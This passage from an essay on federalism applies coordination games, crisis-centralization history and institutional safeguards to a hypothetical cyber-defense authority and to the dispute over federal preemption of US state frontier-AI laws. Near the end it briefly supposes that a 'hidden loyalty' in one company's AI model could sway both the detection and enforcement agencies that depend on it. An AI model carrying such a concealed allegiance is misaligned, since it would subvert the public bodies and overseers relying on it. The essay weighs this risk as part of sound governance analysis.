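How much the center can take from its members depends partly on how much leaving would hurt them. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year more than independence, and leaving would do damage equivalent to 5 a year. The center can take almost 15 a year before a member would leave. If a stronger center raises the benefit to 12 and the damage to 20, it can take almost 32, and members may end up worse off than if they had never joined. De Figueiredo and Weingast also find that the center will treat some members worse than others. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* applies their approach to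 Russia and suggests that when the center is too strong, members no longer benefit from taking part.

William Riker's *Federalism* (1964) argues that political parties can help keep a central government limited. If national politicians depend on state party organizations for their careers, they have reason to defend the states' powers. The Soviet constitution gave the republics a right to secede, but one centralized party controlled them all. This protection may be weaker in the United States today, where parties have become more national since 1964. An international defense authority might have no such parties.

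Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats limits on rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler has reason to respect citizens' rights if enough of them will act together against a violation. A small game with invented payoffs illustrates this problem. Two regions each start with 10, and the center breaks its charter by taking 4 from each. A region that resists loses 1, and the center returns the money only if both resist. Region A's payoff comes first in each pair.

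| | Region B resists | Region B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Region A resists | 9, 9 | 5, 6 |
| Region A gives way | 6, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each region does better by resisting if it sees more than a one-in-four chance that the other will resist. Joint resistance and joint surrender are both stable. If the center expects both regions to resist, it has no reason to break the charter.

The center can avoid this by attacking only one region. Suppose it takes 4 from region A alone. Region B then has 10 if it stays out and 9 if it helps region A. If the center also gives region B 2 of the 4, region B has 12 if it stays out. Region A cannot win alone, so it gives way.

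Region B might still help because it could be the next target. If one refusal ends the alliance for good and the center then targets a random region each year, region B's choice depends on how much it values future income. Without the bribe, refusing saves it 1 now but costs it an average of 2 in each later year, so it should help if it values next year's income at more than a third of this year's. With the bribe, refusing earns it 3 now and costs it an average of 1 in each later year, so it should help only if it values next year's income at more than three-quarters of this year's. If the center always targets the same poor region, region B doesn't have this reason to help.

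A written charter makes coordination easier by defining a breach in advance. "No disconnection longer than 24 hours without the region's consent" works better than a ban on "disproportionate" measures because both regions can check whether 24 hours have passed, and each knows that the other can too.

Even when the rules are clear, a center can break them in small ways that may not justify revolt or secession. If it took 5% of its members' remaining powers at a time, it would hold about 40% of their original powers after ten steps. In *The Robust Federation* (2009), Jenna Bednar argues that a federation needs several overlapping safeguards, including courts, elections, party ties and the structure of the central government. Some can respond mildly to minor breaches, and each can make up for failures in the others. But the safeguards are less able to compensate for one another if they fail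 for the same reason. For example, voters, judges and legislators may all be too frightened to object in an emergency.

### Which way has power moved?

Some historical evidence supports the fear that emergencies strengthen the center. In a 1961 book, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman showed that British public spending rose sharply in both world wars and did not fall back to its earlier level. They thought wars made people accept taxes they would previously have rejected. Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) argued that wars and the Great Depression similarly expanded the American government, leaving behind new agencies, new laws, and a public used to them.

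More recent American figures fit this pattern only partly. According to *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025), the federal share of current government spending declined gradually for three decades, began to rise in 2002, with steps up during the Great Recession and the COVID-19 pandemic, and is now at its highest level since 1988. But the long decline shows that central power can also shrink, and crises do not obviously explain the steady rise between those steps. The measure also excludes benefit payments and grants to the states, and those grants are one of the main ways Washington influences state governments.

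Paolo Dardanelli and colleagues (2019) studied decision-making powers as well as money in Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States. They found that all of these federations except Canada had become more centralized since their founding, especially in lawmaking. This seems to conflict with the Regional Authority Index, which shows authority moving down to regional governments in many countries since 1950. The index scores regional governments on their powers within their own regions and their say in national decisions.

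Both findings can be true, partly because the countries started from different positions. France and Spain had strong centers and later gave their regions more power, while most of the six federations began with fairly independent members. The studies also measure different things. Creating an elected regional assembly raises a country's score on the index, even if the national parliament still decides most of the policies the assembly deals with. Together, the studies are evidence against the idea that power always moves toward the center.

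The research on crises matters most for a defense authority because such an authority mainly deals with emergencies. It also supports Bostrom's suggestion that a careful surveillance project, started in calm times, might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a hasty project in a crisis unnecessary. Governments tend to expand their powers during crises, whether or not they have prepared. But a government in a crisis would inherit the careful project and might remove its safeguards.

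### Who should regulate frontier AI in the United States?

A dispute over state AI laws tests how far a center may override its members. California, New York and Illinois have led the states in writing safety laws for frontier models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

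In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to block one.

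OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn common rules that states have already tried into a national law. Developers would have to assess severe risks, report critical incidents, protect unreleased model weights and pay for an independent audit every year. Once in force, the law would override state laws on the same risks, but states would keep control of other areas, such as youth protection and electricity policy.

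There are good reasons to have one national rule. A dangerous model released in one state can reach all the others, and people in Ohio and Oregon need much the same protection from biological weapons. Federal agencies have classified information and weapons experts that states lack. Separate state laws would also make developers repeat work, and one large state could effectively set the rules for people who never elected its legislature.

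Supporters of state laws can reply that states acted while Congress did not, and that removing their laws before a federal framework exists would leave a gap. OpenAI's proposal avoids this by putting the federal framework in place first, but the December order targeted state laws before a replacement existed. If a later Congress repealed the national rule, or a later president stopped enforcing it, state laws would still provide some oversight unless federal law had displaced them.

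Under OpenAI's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the evaluations by underfunding the agency, and the states could no longer fill the gap. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this plan because the company would have to follow only one set of rules.

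Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states go further, though developers might then have to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. It could also override state laws only while CAISI completed its evaluations on time, so that state powers would return if federal oversight failed.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A defense authority could have one agency watch for attacks and another decide whether to disconnect machines, so that neither could both invent a threat and act on it. This protects little if the second agency cannot check the first's reports, or if one minister appoints and pays the heads of both. The second agency therefore needs its own analysts and an independent budget.

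Using the most dangerous powers could require permission from each of several bodies, as in Buterin's plan for pausing AI hardware. Each body would then have a veto, and Madison warned that an executive with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones.

Expiry dates make legislators reconsider emergency powers, but legislators may renew the powers for fear of being blamed for the next attack. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended it six times and, before it ended in 2017, put several of its powers into ordinary law. South Africa's constitution makes repeated renewal harder. Parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but each further extension needs 60% of the votes.

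The right to leave is useful only to a member that can manage alone. A hospital that has lost its technicians and backups cannot realistically leave, and each new service it accepts from the center may make leaving harder. Leaving may also endanger neighbors on a shared network. A narrower right would let a hospital refuse remote control of its machines as long as it met the minimum security standard and kept sharing warnings.

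Independent courts can stop an unlawful order without breaking up the system. But they are often slow, and a hospital that wins its case after six months has already had to cancel operations. Judges also tend to defer to governments on security, much as EU judges have deferred to lawmakers on subsidiarity. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, rejected only about a dozen of more than 33,000 surveillance requests between 1979 and 2012. This figure may overstate the court's deference, because officials could revise or withdraw weak requests. In 2015, Congress provided for outside experts to give the court other views in important cases.

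None of these safeguards does much about a private company that all the public bodies depend on. If the agencies for detection and force both use one company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect both. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become centers of power, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It bases this on what the systems do, without claiming that they are persons, and proposes a federalized, polycentric system of checks among all four.

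Treating AI systems as separate centers of power could help the companies behind them avoid responsibility. A company that trains a model, runs it and decides who may use it still has a great deal of control. A constitution might let fifty regions refuse a central order, but if they all relied on one company to monitor their networks, that company could make refusal impractical by suspending its service.
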